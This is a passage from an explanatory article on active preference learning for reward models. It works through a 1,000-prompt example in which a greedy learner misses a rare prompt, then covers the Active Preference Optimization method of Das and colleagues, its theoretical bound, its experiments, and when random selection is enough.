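With N = 1,000 and T = 50 labels, the construction gives θ* a length of 2 log(N − 1), or 13.8, so θ* is about (6.9, 12.0). The better answer is then worth 6.9 units more on every prompt, including the exceptional one, and wins 99.9% of comparisons.

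The learner misses the exceptional prompt in all 50 draws with probability 0.999⁵⁰, or about 0.95. If it does, all 50 answers favour the better option with probability 0.95, so both happen with probability 0.905. The best fit of length at most 13.8 is then (13.8, 0), since a larger first weight makes the answers more probable and the second weight doesn't affect them. For the exceptional prompt, this fit predicts a reward difference of −6.9, but the true difference is 6.9, so the learner picks the worse option and loses 6.9 units on that prompt.

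Averaged over all 1,000 prompts, the loss is only 0.007. The worst-case loss grows with the number of prompts, N, because the reward scale does. With a million prompts, the loss on the exceptional prompt would be 13.8, but the average would be 0.00001.

The growing scale simplifies the proof, but the failure does not depend on it. Suppose θ* has length 1, so that the better answer wins only 62% of the time. A learner that sets unmeasured weights to zero would still pick the worse answer on the exceptional prompt with probability about 0.9, and would lose half a unit there.

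Labelling each prompt once would take 1,000 labels. Random sampling needs about 2,300 labels for a 90% chance of including the exceptional prompt. A D-optimal learner with λ = 1 needs at most two labels, because the exceptional prompt has the largest uncertainty after one query about an ordinary prompt.

### Active Preference Optimization

The algorithm that Das and colleagues propose, Active Preference Optimization (APO), makes this choice. In each round, it computes √(xᵀH⁻¹x) for every pair of answers to every prompt and queries the pair with the largest value. At the end, it averages the estimates of θ from all rounds and picks the best answer to each prompt under the average. Das and colleagues prove that the gap at the worst prompt is of order

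d√(κ/T),

up to logarithms and factors that depend on the largest possible length of θ*. An earlier method by Mehta and colleagues, which chose the second answer at random, had a bound proportional to κ instead of √κ.

This bound is too loose to be of much use in the paper's own example. If the learner allows weights of length up to 13.8, κ is about N², or a million, so √(κ/T) falls below 1 only after a million labels, a thousand times as many as it takes to label every prompt. APO succeeds quickly there because of how it chooses prompts, but the theorem does not reflect that speed.

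Das and colleagues tested a batch version that uses V instead of H. In the first experiment, GPT-2 learned to write positive film reviews from up to 5,000 comparisons labelled by a sentiment classifier. With 5% of the comparisons, APO produced a more accurate reward model than random selection did with 40%. A language model trained with the reward model that APO learned from 10% of the data beat one trained with random selection's best reward model in 60% of head-to-head comparisons.

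The second experiment used Anthropic's helpful and harmless prompts and Gemma-2B, with a larger reward model in place of people. With 2,000 labels each, APO again beat random selection 60% to 40%. But the test probably favoured APO. Das and colleagues built the training set so that 56% of its pairs were near-ties, compared with 43% of the available pairs, and expected random selection to do worse as a result. Pairs with very different features are less likely to be near-ties, so APO would tend to avoid near-ties. On the human scores in PRISM, where nobody had arranged the data this way, APO did worse than random selection.

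### When greedy learning is enough

These results are compatible because they make different assumptions about coverage, the penalty and the loss. If the loss is an average over typical prompts and the reference policy often gives good answers, a greedy learner learns what it needs from random prompts. The experiments by Oh and colleagues, in which random selection was hard to beat, probably fit this description. Oh and colleagues first trained each language model on the dataset's preferred answers, so the model could already give good answers when preference learning began.

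A learner that may never see an important prompt has more to gain from a design. In the 1,000-prompt example, the average loss of 0.007 might be acceptable if the exceptional prompt asks for a poem in an obscure metre, but not if it describes a rare medical emergency. A stronger penalty does not solve this problem, because it limits how far the model can move towards either a right or a wrong answer, and the learner still has no information about which is which.

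Choosing better prompts does not help when the model rarely gives the best answer. Suppose the learner, like Asghari and colleagues', generates 16 answers to a prompt and picks the most informative pair. If the reference policy gives the best answer once in 22,000 attempts, the chance that the 16 include it is less than 0.1%. A D-optimal design can't select an answer the model hasn't generated, so the learner has to change what the model writes. XPO does this with optimism, and randomised exploration can do it if the learner trains a policy on each reward function it draws and keeps the penalty weak enough for that policy to give unusual answers.
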